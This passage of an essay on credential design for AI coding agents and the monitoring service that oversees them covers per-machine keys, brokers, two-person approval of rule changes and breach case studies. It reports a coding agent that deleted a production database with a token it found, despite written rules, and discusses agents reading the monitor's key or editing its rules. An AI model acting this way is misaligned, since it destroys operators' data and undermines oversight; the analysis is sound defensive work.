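| At an issuer that trusts the platform | a signed statement of identity | a short-lived narrow key |

A company takes a smaller risk if it installs the client before the agent and then erases every trace of the powerful key. This is hard to sustain with containers, because the company may rebuild them every day, and each rebuild would bring the key back.

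HashiCorp's tutorial shows how easily this happens. Its appendix replaces the outside identity provider with a local signing key so that readers can test the controls without a provider. The last step launches a real coding agent through a script that uses that signing key on the same machine. The agent receives a narrow token, but anyone who can read the signing key can create tokens with different permissions. That is harmless in a laboratory exercise. A company that used the script in daily work would still have a powerful key, stored in a different file.

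### Tying a key to its holder

A narrow bearer key still works for anyone who copies it. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes a way to prevent this, called DPoP. The client generates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The client must then sign a new proof for every request, covering the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the public key tied to the token.

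Somebody who finds the token in a log then cannot use it. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so the connection has to protect that content from alteration. A more important limit for monitored machines, as Fett and colleagues acknowledge, is that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an adversary can run code in the same context as the client. Such code can have the machine sign new requests while the client is online, even if the private key cannot leave the machine.

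An AI agent that shares the client's account is in that position. Tying the organisation-wide key to machine 17 would stop strangers from using it elsewhere, but the agent would still have access to a working key, so the company also needs to narrow what the agent's key permits.

The design in *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) tries to close this gap by moving signing into a separate program that keeps its private keys in secure hardware. Each combination of agent and service has its own key, and the program signs only for processes it launched. A person sets the limits in a mandate, a statement she signs with the same kind of passkey people use to sign in to websites. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date.

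An agent can delegate to another agent only if its mandate allows it. The second mandate cannot add services or actions, expire later than the first, or accept weaker protection for the keys. Every signature carries a counter that must rise, so if two copies of a key are in use, the service will eventually receive a counter that hasn't risen and revoke the key.

Nobody has built the whole system yet, and its security analysis is informal. On most desktop computers, the hardware can protect a key from copying but cannot prove which process asked for a signature. Ordinary software checks the process instead, and someone with administrator rights can defeat that check. Cloud machines offer better assurance if their hardware also isolates and measures the agent's software.

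### Expiry and renewal

A client cannot renew its access with its current key alone, because a new key must expire no later than the one used to issue it. Without this condition, machine 17's client could use each day's key to issue the next day's and keep its access indefinitely. A longer-lasting authority, which in the example is the broker, must therefore issue the replacement. The client proves that it holds the current key, and the broker confirms that machine 17 is still on its list before issuing the new key under its own authority. The new key's permissions and reach must still be no greater than those of the key it replaces.

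*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, recommends a broker that works this way. Its keys last five minutes by default. An agent can renew its key a limited number of times, with the same permissions or fewer, and the broker logs each renewal. If the company in the example allowed 29 renewals of a 24-hour key, each machine would have to enrol again after 30 days.

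To show the danger of longer token lifetimes, Artis considers 100 agents that finish their tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. He calculates that over 1,000 rounds a day, the tokens would remain valid for 21,666 agent-hours after the work had ended. But a day has room for only 720 two-minute rounds, which gives 15,600 agent-hours. The corrected figure still supports his point, although it counts the hours in which a stolen token would have worked and does not measure how often tokens are stolen.

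A five-minute key suits an agent with a short task. A monitoring client that runs all day would have to renew such a key at least 288 times a day, or 57,600 times across the company's machines, and a broker failure of a few minutes would cut off every client. If keys last 24 hours and clients renew them after 12, the engineer has at least 12 hours to repair the broker before any machine loses access.

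StepSecurity's narrow keys last up to a year and cannot be extended, so a customer has to create a new key and revoke the old one. The service sends a warning before a key expires. Its organisation key has a primary and a secondary version, so customers can move programs to one before they change the other. SurrealDB can replace a key's secret without changing the key's permissions, but the old secret stops working immediately and the client fails until it receives the new one.

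### Revoking one agent and attributing its actions

When the engineer revokes machine 17's key after a leak, she also has to stop the broker from renewing it, or whoever holds the current key may get the next one before the revocation takes effect. Artis's design can revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or everything that descends from one delegation. Revoking all of machine 17's tokens is the right choice here. His target is for a revocation to reach every service in under 30 seconds.

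Services that verify keys without contacting the issuer are faster and keep working when the issuer is down, but they may accept a revoked key until they receive notice of the revocation. Birgisson and colleagues list four general responses: using very short lifetimes, requiring fresh proof, having services check an outside list, and splitting authority so that a holder must gather several pieces each time. A 24-hour key relies on the list, so if the list fails, a leaked key could work until it expires.

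SurrealDB lets administrators permanently disable a key by marking it as revoked. The key's record is kept, because deleting it would also delete evidence. The record includes the key's name, its creation date, its last use and which key created it, so an investigator can trace any key back to the root.

Separate keys also make the record of events more reliable. With the shared key, the monitoring service had to accept whatever machine name the client gave. With separate keys, it can take the name from the key and reject events labelled with a different name. Such a record can be detailed. For each request made on Danielle's behalf, Vault's log lists the agent, the two policies that allowed the request and the exact permissions in the session's token.

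A key identifies a machine's client more reliably than it identifies a program, because events sent by the client and the coding agent look the same if the agent can read the client's key. *Agent Authenticator* proposes that the separate signing program record each request it signs or refuses, and chain the records so that later deletions can be detected. The records omit actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, unless the agent's own software reports them.

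### Managing 200 keys

The engineer had a sensible reason for choosing one key, which is easier to keep track of than 200. Separate keys mean 200 expiry dates, 200 entries in a list, and a broker that somebody has to maintain. Some tools also take a lot of setup. HashiCorp's tutorial requires a test version of Vault's paid edition, an enterprise plan with an identity provider, and more than a dozen configuration steps before the agent can read its first secret.

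Most of that work protects an agent whose permissions depend on which developer it serves and what it is doing. The monitoring clients all need the same two permissions, so the broker can use one template and fill in the machine's number. Probo's enrolment takes one request from the client. The engineer already runs an installation script on every machine, and the new script differs only in the token. Software then handles the renewals and notifies her of the machines that fail.

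The shared key is simple until it leaks, and then she has to replace it everywhere at once. Replacing separate keys is routine, and the company tests the process every day. The list of separate keys also shows which machines have a client and when each last reported, which a shared key cannot show.

A company with five machines and no broker could create five keys by hand, each expiring after a year, in less than an hour and get most of the benefit. A larger company whose vendor limits the number of keys could issue one to each group of machines. For 200 machines, ten keys for groups of 20 are easier to manage than 200 separate keys, but each leaked key would reach 20 machines, and the service could trace an event only to the group.

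## Who holds the power to change the rules

Once every client has its own narrow key, no client's key can edit the monitoring rules. Somebody still has to edit them, for example when agents start using new tools. The company has to decide who can change the rules, from where, and with whose agreement.

The company also has to decide what to do with the organisation-wide key, and often the best choice is to revoke it. Watcher's API accepts both short-lived tokens from a person's sign-in and organisation keys, which Apollo Research recommends for unattended services. If people sign in to edit the rules and the clients report with their own keys, the old key is no longer needed. If an unattended program has to edit the rules, the company should give that program a key used only for that job and keep the key off every machine where an agent runs.

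### Where the power can live

In the simplest arrangement, the person who changes the rules signs in with a password and a second factor, such as a hardware token. A thief who has only the password cannot get in. But the second factor only shows that she was present at sign-in. Her browser then holds a session token, and a program that can read it can edit rules in her name until the token expires, so she should edit rules on a computer with no agent on it. *Agent Authenticator* requires fresh approval for some agent actions, which is a stricter check because each approval covers one action and can come from another device.

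A deployment pipeline is a program that installs changes after people have reviewed them. Nobody edits the rules on the server directly. The company has to trust the reviewers, the settings that require their approval, and whoever administers the pipeline.

A vault stores secrets, such as keys, and releases them to callers that prove their identity. In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, the attacker passed this check with a leaked secret, according to Help Net Security. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a partial remedy in version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, which accepts identity documents that follow SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs. A program that already has such a document needs no separate secret to open the vault. However good the identity check is, a program that receives a key from the vault can copy it.

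A broker can keep the key and make the call itself, so the caller receives only the result.

| Where the power is | What the company has to trust | What an intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a second factor | the person, her computer and the sign-in provider | her signed-in session |
| A pipeline | the reviewers, the approval settings and the pipeline's administrators | two people's accounts, or control of the pipeline |
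| A vault | the identity check and every program that may fetch the key | the identity of one permitted program |
| A broker | its code, its list of permitted requests and its administrators | control of the broker, or a permitted request that does harm |

A pipeline is usually the best way to change rules because it can require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. Vaults and brokers are more useful when a program, which may be the pipeline itself, has to use a powerful key.

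### Two keys for one lock

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder call the need for a second person's agreement "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and a nuclear weapon fires only if two people give the correct command. The paper also mentions a file that changes only if two users agree, which is close to what a company needs for its rules. Separation of privilege requires two people for the same job, unlike separation of duties, which gives different jobs to different people.

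To change a rule, one person proposes the new text and another approves exactly that text. A separate system records the change where neither person can alter the record. The separate system is necessary because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warn, a clever attacker can undo records of tampering that a computer stores internally. The company could send each record to an append-only log run by another team.

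A small calculation shows how much the second person helps. Let *p* be the probability that an intruder takes over one particular person's account in a year, and let *c* be the probability of an event that exposes both accounts at once, such as a breach of the sign-in provider. If the accounts are otherwise independent, the probability that an intruder can change a rule is:

- with one person: c + (1 − c)p
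- with two people: c + (1 − c)p²

If *p* is one in a hundred and *c* is one in a thousand, the risk is about 1.1% with one person and 0.11% with two, a tenfold reduction. Without the shared sign-in provider, the reduction would be a hundredfold. These values are illustrative, but a company that already requires two people should probably pay most attention to whatever the two have in common.

The company also has to protect the approval requirement itself. To find out whether a user could get access to a file, Saltzer and Schroeder check whether he has access now, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. An administrator who cannot edit a rule alone may still be able to turn off the approval requirement, or create a second account and approve his own proposal from it, so those changes need two people as well.

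### One change to one rule

Suppose one of the company's 30 rules holds a command for a person's approval whenever the monitor scores it 4 or higher. Developers complain about the delays, so an engineer wants to raise the threshold to 5. In the past week, the 200 agents attempted 900 commands that scored exactly 4, and reviewers refused 6 of them. With the higher threshold, there would have been 900 fewer interruptions that week, but the 6 refused commands would have run.

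1. The engineer changes the number in a copy of the rules file and submits it with her reason and the week's figures. She has no permission to put it into force.
2. A security lead, who can read all events but cannot edit the rules, looks up the 6 refused commands. All of them would have changed a production database.
3. He sends the proposal back. She revises it so that the score rises to 5 for everything except database commands.
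4. He approves the revised text. If anyone edits it afterwards, the approval lapses.
5. The pipeline checks that two different people proposed and approved the change. It installs the file on the monitoring server and sends both names, both versions and the time to the separate log.
6. The clients fetch the new rules within a few minutes, and the engineer checks that all 200 have them.

If 40 of the 900 commands involved databases, the revised rule avoids 860 interruptions and still stops the 6 that people refused. The engineer was honest and her figures were accurate, but she hadn't looked at what the 6 commands did.

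Watcher can support most of this process. Normally, one person with the right permission can put new client settings into effect by saving them. According to Apollo Research, companies that host Watcher themselves can instead supply the settings as a file on the server, for example from a repository where colleagues review each change. While the file is in place, the settings page is read-only and the API rejects edits. If a running server receives an invalid file, it ignores the file and keeps the previous settings.

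This arrangement has two gaps. Anyone who can remove the file and restart the server can return editing to the administrators, which also restores the settings they last saved, perhaps a year earlier. The file also covers only the clients' settings, so one person with org:settings:write can still change the retention period and the score at which Watcher flags a session. Similarly, a company can fix the alert address on the server, but an administrator can still switch alerts off. A company that wants every important change to require two people has to restrict access to the server and give very few people org:settings:write.

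### Keys that the agent never holds

A broker can issue narrow keys, as in the exchange for the 200 machines, or it can keep a key and make calls for an agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a group of healthcare agents that uses the second method. A small broker runs in a container beside each agent. The agent sends its request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The broker also limits the number, size and destinations of the agent's requests. An earlier audit had found credentials scattered across settings files, some of which every account on the machine could read. Now an intruder who takes over an agent can send requests through the broker but cannot take the keys.

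Commercial products do much the same for the keys that agents use to call language models. According to NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API*, an agent in NemoClaw connects only to a local gateway, and software outside the agent's sandbox adds the real key as the request leaves. Docker also adds keys to requests it intercepts from its sandboxes. The developer supplies those keys through environment variables, often in her account's start-up file, so an agent she runs outside the sandbox could still read them.

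*aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the broker on a different machine from the agent. The agent writes a named placeholder where the key would go, and the broker substitutes the real key only after authorising the call. Because the broker controls only the calls that pass through it, the design adds a check for tools that overlap with the broker's and a network setting that makes the broker the agent's only route out. The paper ranks keeping the keys on the broker as the strongest protection, because a call that avoids the broker has no key to use. The software passed all 58 of its developers' tests, including some for edits to the log and deletions from it. These tests check the code against its design and are weaker evidence of how the system would withstand an outside attacker.

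*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) replaces the key with permission to perform particular actions, such as calling a web service in a fixed format. A broker ties each permission to one session, so a copy should not work in another session. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it.

Brokers are better at protecting a key than at controlling its use. *AI Identity* discusses how an attacker's text can trick a correctly authenticated agent, the "confused deputy", into using its privileges on the wrong target. If a broker held the organisation-wide key and forwarded every request, the agent on machine 17 could edit the rules without seeing the key. A broker for the monitoring service should refuse rule edits from agents and accept them only from the pipeline, after approval.

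### A test of one broker

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. Despite its name, it works as a broker. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the product adds the key to requests to that connector's configured address.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. Each gave code in a sandbox a single connector, one for GitHub and the other for FRED, a source of economic data. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each check in advance. The code looked for keys in 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations, and tried to get credentials from the cloud provider. It also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, so a leaked key would have appeared in the reply.

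All 16 checks, in seven categories, gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request as authenticated although the code held no key. OpenAI's service, which neither connector covered, replied that authentication was missing. The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing.

No request of this kind succeeded in the FRED experiment, because the product sent the key in a request header and FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues reported this failure separately from the 16 security checks. The failure disclosed nothing, but it leaves the GitHub connector as the best evidence, and they tested that connector against only two echo services and one unrelated service.

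They also rated eight threats before and after the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5. Four of the ratings were:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An agent finds a key where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| Text from outside misdirects the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A broker hides a key without limiting what the key permits, so an agent can still delete data if the key allows it.

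Sixteen checks are too few to estimate how often the product fails. Even if they had been independent random trials, 16 passes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers did not test redirected requests or a connector whose destination an attacker controls. They also did not check whether the product's log is complete or who can administer it, and a company choosing where to keep the power to change its rules would need to know both.

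### The monitoring client in its own container

A company can also separate the client from the agent on the same machine by running the client and its key in a sidecar, a container beside the agent's. This is weaker than keeping the key on a different machine, because both containers run on the same computer. Apollo Research presents the arrangement as design guidance rather than a finished template, and lists what remains exposed after each protection.

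| Protection | Remaining limit |
|---|---|
| Only the client's container has the key | whoever controls the host computer can inspect both containers |
| The containers have separate processes and networks | both depend on the host's kernel, the core of its operating system |
| The agent's container can send the client only known kinds of event | the program that passes them on must itself be secure |
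| The company fixes and verifies software versions | anyone who may rebuild the container image remains trusted |
| The system restarts a failed client | some events may still be missing after a long outage |

The company also has to choose what happens when the client fails. Agents that carry on are unmonitored, but if they have to wait, Apollo Research warns that a Watcher outage also stops development. If the central service failed for half an hour, 200 waiting agents would lose a total of 100 hours of work. That loss might be worth accepting for agents that can change production systems, but probably not for those that only run tests.

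Apollo Research advises customers to test that the agent's container cannot read the client's credentials or interfere with the client. They should also confirm that events still arrive, because a well-isolated client may fail to report.

On machine 17, a sidecar is a sensible place to keep the client's narrow key, but not a key that can edit the rules. This is because a developer who administers her own laptop can inspect both containers, and so can any program with her administrator rights.

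### The broker as a target

Moving authority from 200 machines to one service gives attackers a single valuable target. Breaches in 2025 and 2026 support this objection. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) reports that attackers reached Vercel, a cloud platform, through an employee's credentials, which they had obtained from an AI company's Google Workspace app. They then gained further access through environment variables that Vercel lets people mark as "non-sensitive". In 2025 the same group breached Salesloft Drift and used tokens to reach data in Salesforce.

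A case at Northflank, which hosts applications, is closer to the broker's situation because customers stored secrets there. *Northflank Breach* (Sreedharan, 2026) relays a BleepingComputer report that Northflank told customers to replace every credential on its platform after a breach led to unauthorised use of their AI keys. Sreedharan had not verified the report independently.

One broker is easier to guard than 200 laptops, so none of this favours the shared key. The objection is stronger against an outside broker that serves many companies, because an attacker who breaks into it gains access to all of them and each customer has little control over the broker's security.

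A company can make its broker a less valuable target by limiting what it can access. Saltzer and Schroeder compare uniformly protected information to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. The broker that issues the clients' keys doesn't have permission to edit rules, so the company should keep the pipeline's key, which does have that permission, in a separate store with different administrators. Sreedharan also recommends preparing a replacement plan before any warning arrives, listing each secret, its owner and how quickly the company could replace it.

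### Urgent changes

Requiring two people to approve a rule change takes time, and some changes are urgent. At two in the morning, a new rule might block every test command, or agents might start deleting files they should keep. If each of the 200 agents takes one action a minute, a 40-minute wait for an approver means 8,000 actions under the wrong rule.

The company can approve some urgent changes in advance. Two people have already reviewed the previous version of the rules, so one person could be allowed to restore it alone. Versions older than that should still need approval, because they may lack blocks that the company has since added. One person could also tighten a rule without approval, since the likely harm is lost work. The tighter rule should expire after a day unless someone else confirms it, because a bad one could stop all 200 agents.

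For other emergencies, the company can keep an account that lets one person edit the rules. Its credential should be kept off every monitored machine and separate from everyday sign-ins. The person should have to write down a reason before using the account. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a "prescript", a rule people must follow before they get access, which makes them consider whether they need it. Access could end after an hour, and a second person could review how it was used the next working day.

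The system that opens the account should alert the security team and write to the separate log before it grants access. If the monitoring service sent the alert instead, the person using the account might be able to switch the alert off first. Frequent use of the account may mean that someone is avoiding review or that ordinary approval takes too long.

### Agents that maintain the rules

A company may reasonably ask an AI agent to read 900 held commands and find a better threshold, because the work is tedious. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent is not "an inherently trusted decision-maker" and that something outside it must evaluate the actions it proposes. For the monitoring rules, this means the agent's key lets it read the relevant findings and propose a change, but not approve or install the change or alter the approval settings.

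The agent also needs its own identity. If it submitted proposals under the engineer's account, she would appear in the log as the author of changes she might never have read. Even with a separate identity for the agent, if she approved the changes she had asked for, only one person would have considered each change. The approver should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task, at least when the change loosens a rule.

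That approver should read both the agent's summary and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new rules, which ordinary software can produce. The summary may be wrong or leave out the line that matters. An agent can write proposals much faster than people can read them, so the company should limit how many it submits in a week.

A second agent could check proposals for errors before a person sees them, but it should not replace that person. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and misleading text in the record could influence both. These shared failures would make *c*, the chance in the earlier calculation that both approvals fail together, much larger.

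## How far narrow keys limit damage

Keys will still leak after the company gives each of its 200 clients an agent key and moves the power to edit rules to a pipeline, but narrow keys reduce the damage from each leak. The damage depends on which operations the key allows, how far it reaches, how long it lasts, and how soon somebody notices the misuse and revokes it.

### The damage one leak permits

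Some harm builds up day by day, for example when an intruder reads each day's new events. For harm of that kind, a rough upper limit is:

D = h × R × min(L, N)

Here *h* is the most harm that the permitted operations can do to one machine in a day, and *R* is the number of machines the key can reach. *L* is the key's remaining lifetime in days, and *N* is the number of days until the company revokes it. The formula takes the smaller of *L* and *N* because the key stops working when it expires or is revoked, whichever comes first. The formula doesn't suit a deletion, which can do all its harm in seconds.

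Reach is the easiest factor to quantify. In the earlier illustration, each of the 200 machines has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking its key in a year.

| | One shared key | 200 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | about 18% | about 18% |
| Machines exposed by one leak | 200 | 1 |
| Expected number of machines exposed in a year | about 36 | 0.2 |

A leak of the shared key exposes every machine, so the expected number of machines exposed in a year is 0.181 × 200, or about 36. With separate keys it is 0.001 × 200, or 0.2. The average of 36 is a little misleading, since in any one year the shared key exposes either all 200 machines or none.

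The table also understates the difference, because it counts machines and ignores operations. Machine 17's own key can neither read events nor change rules.

Counting how long a stolen key works widens the gap further. If the company takes 21 days to notice a leak, the shared key gives an expected 762 machine-days of exposure a year. Separate keys that expire after 24 hours give at most 0.2 machine-days, provided the thief cannot renew them. If the thief can renew a key as the client does, the exposure rises to 4.2 machine-days.

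This assumes that the machines leak independently, so it leaves out events that expose every key at once. An intruder might break into the broker, or a faulty installation script might copy each machine's key to a public folder. If the yearly chance of such an event is *c*, the expected number of exposed machines is 200*c* plus (1 − *c*) times the earlier figure.

| Chance of a common failure | Shared key | Separate keys | Advantage of separate keys |
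|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.3 | 0.2 | 181-fold |
| 0.1% | 36.4 | 0.4 | 91-fold |
| 1% | 37.9 | 2.2 | 17-fold |

Separate keys remain much better in every row. In the last row, though, the common failure accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 machines, so the company would gain more from guarding the broker than from making individual machines safer.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database that those companies depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a little over 30 hours later. Press reports such as Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mostly retell his account, so the useful confirmation comes from Railway, which hosted the database.

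According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in staging, the area where developers test changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found a Railway token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

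Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data from its disaster backups. Tom's Hardware reproduces a post of 27 April in which the founder confirmed the recovery, so the loss was temporary, lasting days.

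The agent's reasons are less certain. Crane quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. It is clearer that instructions didn't protect the database, since the agent was working under written rules against destructive actions.

The two accounts also conflict over how far Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment within a project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

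The disagreement affects what a narrower key would have changed. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live service, and a token for that work would have had to reach production. In that case, only a limit on which operations the token allowed would have saved the database. The ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in how much they can reach, and he mentions detailed permissions only for outside applications that act for a user. Railway's existing scopes may therefore not have been narrow enough for this job.

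An expiry date might have been enough, because a token that expired when the domain work ended would have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry would not have helped if the agent had found the token an hour after its creation.

### METR's model key

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, leaked a key that was already fairly narrow. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. The server was open to the internet behind a Google sign-in, but a fault in the researcher's application silently switched the sign-in off. The server stayed exposed for several days, and an attacker obtained a key from it.

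The key gave access to publicly released AI models through METR's general account. The attacker used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. The key did not give access to unreleased models or confidential information about AI companies, which the researcher could not access either. METR and its outside security consultants found no sign that the attacker gained access beyond that one key.

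Limits on operations and reach therefore worked as intended, and turned a possible breach of other companies' secrets into a large bill that nobody had to pay. The key had no effective limit on quantity, however. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff were used to heavy usage and to spurious error messages, because they run large evaluations.
- Its internal dashboard did not show every user when requests were hitting the account's limits.
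- The credits were free, so no rising bill gave a warning, and there was no way to set a spending limit on a key of this type.

A spending limit would have helped most. The attacker used about $28,600 of credits a day on average, so a cap of $50,000 would have stopped him within two days at that rate. Replacing the key daily would have been less reliable, because the attacker had given himself lasting access to the server and could probably have collected each new key. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

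A second case, from May, shows how access can grow without anyone changing a permission. METR had accidentally exposed a way to run read-only queries on a database of evaluation results. Queries covered public data by default, but a bug also allowed access to unpublished data. That data should have come only from non-sensitive models, but somebody had mistakenly put some sensitive records in the same database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes no attacker used it. A key limited to a "non-sensitive" database still gives access to any sensitive records stored there by mistake.

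### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. To pass on what visitors write, Drift connects to a customer's other services, often including Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. Each connection uses a token, which Drift stored. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from many of Drift's customers.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is an upper estimate of the number of victims. Nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were affected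 by the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

Each of these customers had its own tokens, which did not open any other customer's records. But all the tokens were in one place, so the attacker could take them together. The independence assumption leaves out this kind of common failure, and the broker is where the monitoring company is most exposed to it.

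What the stolen tokens could open still determined how much each customer lost. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were unaffected and that a single email account had been open to the attacker. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, explains that the stolen email tokens opened only mailboxes that a customer had connected to Drift.

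Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, had connected Drift to Salesforce and lost much more. The attacker first logged in on 12 August and spent several days working out what the token could read. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare had used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. This probably required creating new records, but it seems unlikely to have required reading every support case. A token without permission to read those cases would have prevented most of the loss.

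Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign of misuse. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker mainly wanted such credentials and searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. Anyone who stole a monitoring record containing secrets from agents' sessions could search it in the same way.

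Two other customers, both security companies, offer a rough comparison. Okta had told Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's network addresses. When the attacker tried the token from elsewhere, Salesforce refused it, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Zscaler had no such restriction, and the attacker took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. CyberScoop reports that Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. Revoking the token in July would have prevented the loss.

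The comparison between Okta and Zscaler has limits, because they differed in more than one setting and Okta sells products that restrict tokens. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the attack looked automated and that the attackers "were not persistent". A more patient attacker might have sent requests from inside Drift's network, which the address restriction would have allowed. Later that year, attackers took tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, and the same kind of control protected Okta again. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) claims only that such controls "buy time" when an attacker has hundreds of organisations' tokens to choose from.

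### When noticing helps

The three incidents differ greatly in how long the harm took and how long the victim took to learn of it.

| Incident | Time the main harm took | Time until the victim knew |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | less than 10 minutes |
| METR | about three weeks | about three weeks |
| Cloudflare, through Drift | just over 3 minutes | 6 days |

Faster detection would have helped METR most, because the harm grew at a steady rate. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose founder was publicly complaining to Railway within ten minutes. At Cloudflare, the copying was too quick to interrupt, but the attacker had first logged in more than four days earlier, so an alert about a login from an unfamiliar address could have prevented the copying.

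A supplier's warning may come too late or leave out important facts. On 20 August, Salesloft published a notice asking customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention the stolen tokens. Three days later, Cloudflare learned that the breach had affected it.

No victim in these incidents ran the same system with both a broad key and a narrow one, so each claim about what a narrow key would have changed is inferred from the permissions. The incidents also can't show how often narrowing works, because a narrow key that leaked and did little harm would rarely make the news. They do show which limit was missing each time, and it was not always the same one.

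### Harm within the permitted scope

A narrow key still gives an agent the access its job requires, and that access may be enough to do harm. An agent that has to edit a repository can also ruin it, and one that has to update a customer table can fill it with nonsense.

The usual controls are to make actions reversible and to require approval for those that can't be reversed. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through its API, according to Abdelwahab. With that delay in place, PocketOS could have restored its database in minutes. But a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be permanently lost on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen, so the delay has to be longer than the longest time the company might take to respond.

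An undo feature also covers only the actions its designers anticipated. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS received. A reply explained that Railway's safeguard applies when somebody deletes a whole volume. This customer had run a destructive command inside the database, which left the volume in place and would look like ordinary use to Railway's systems.

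A company can't undo a leak of data that an agent is allowed to read. If the agent sends a customer list to a stranger, the company can revoke the agent's key but can't retrieve the list. Limiting how many records the agent can open helps by slowing theft. A support agent that normally opens 40 customer records a day could have a cap of 100, and a thief with its key would then need 100 days to copy 10,000 records. The cap would not protect the first 100 records or stop an attacker who wanted only one particular record.

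### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm on behalf of someone who has no key. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its home directory.

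Tymshare's billing records were in that directory too. A customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills. The customer had no permission to change the file, and the compiler had followed its instructions correctly.

Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. Tymshare let it write in the home directory, and the customer let it write debugging notes. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked the operating system to open a file. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. The conditions for opening a file had also become complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

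Narrower permission would have only partly helped Tymshare. If the compiler could have written only to the statistics file in the directory, the bills would have been safe. But a customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it, as Hardy hints when he reminds readers that this file needs protection too. Least privilege reduces the damage a misled program can do, but it doesn't prevent the program from being misled.

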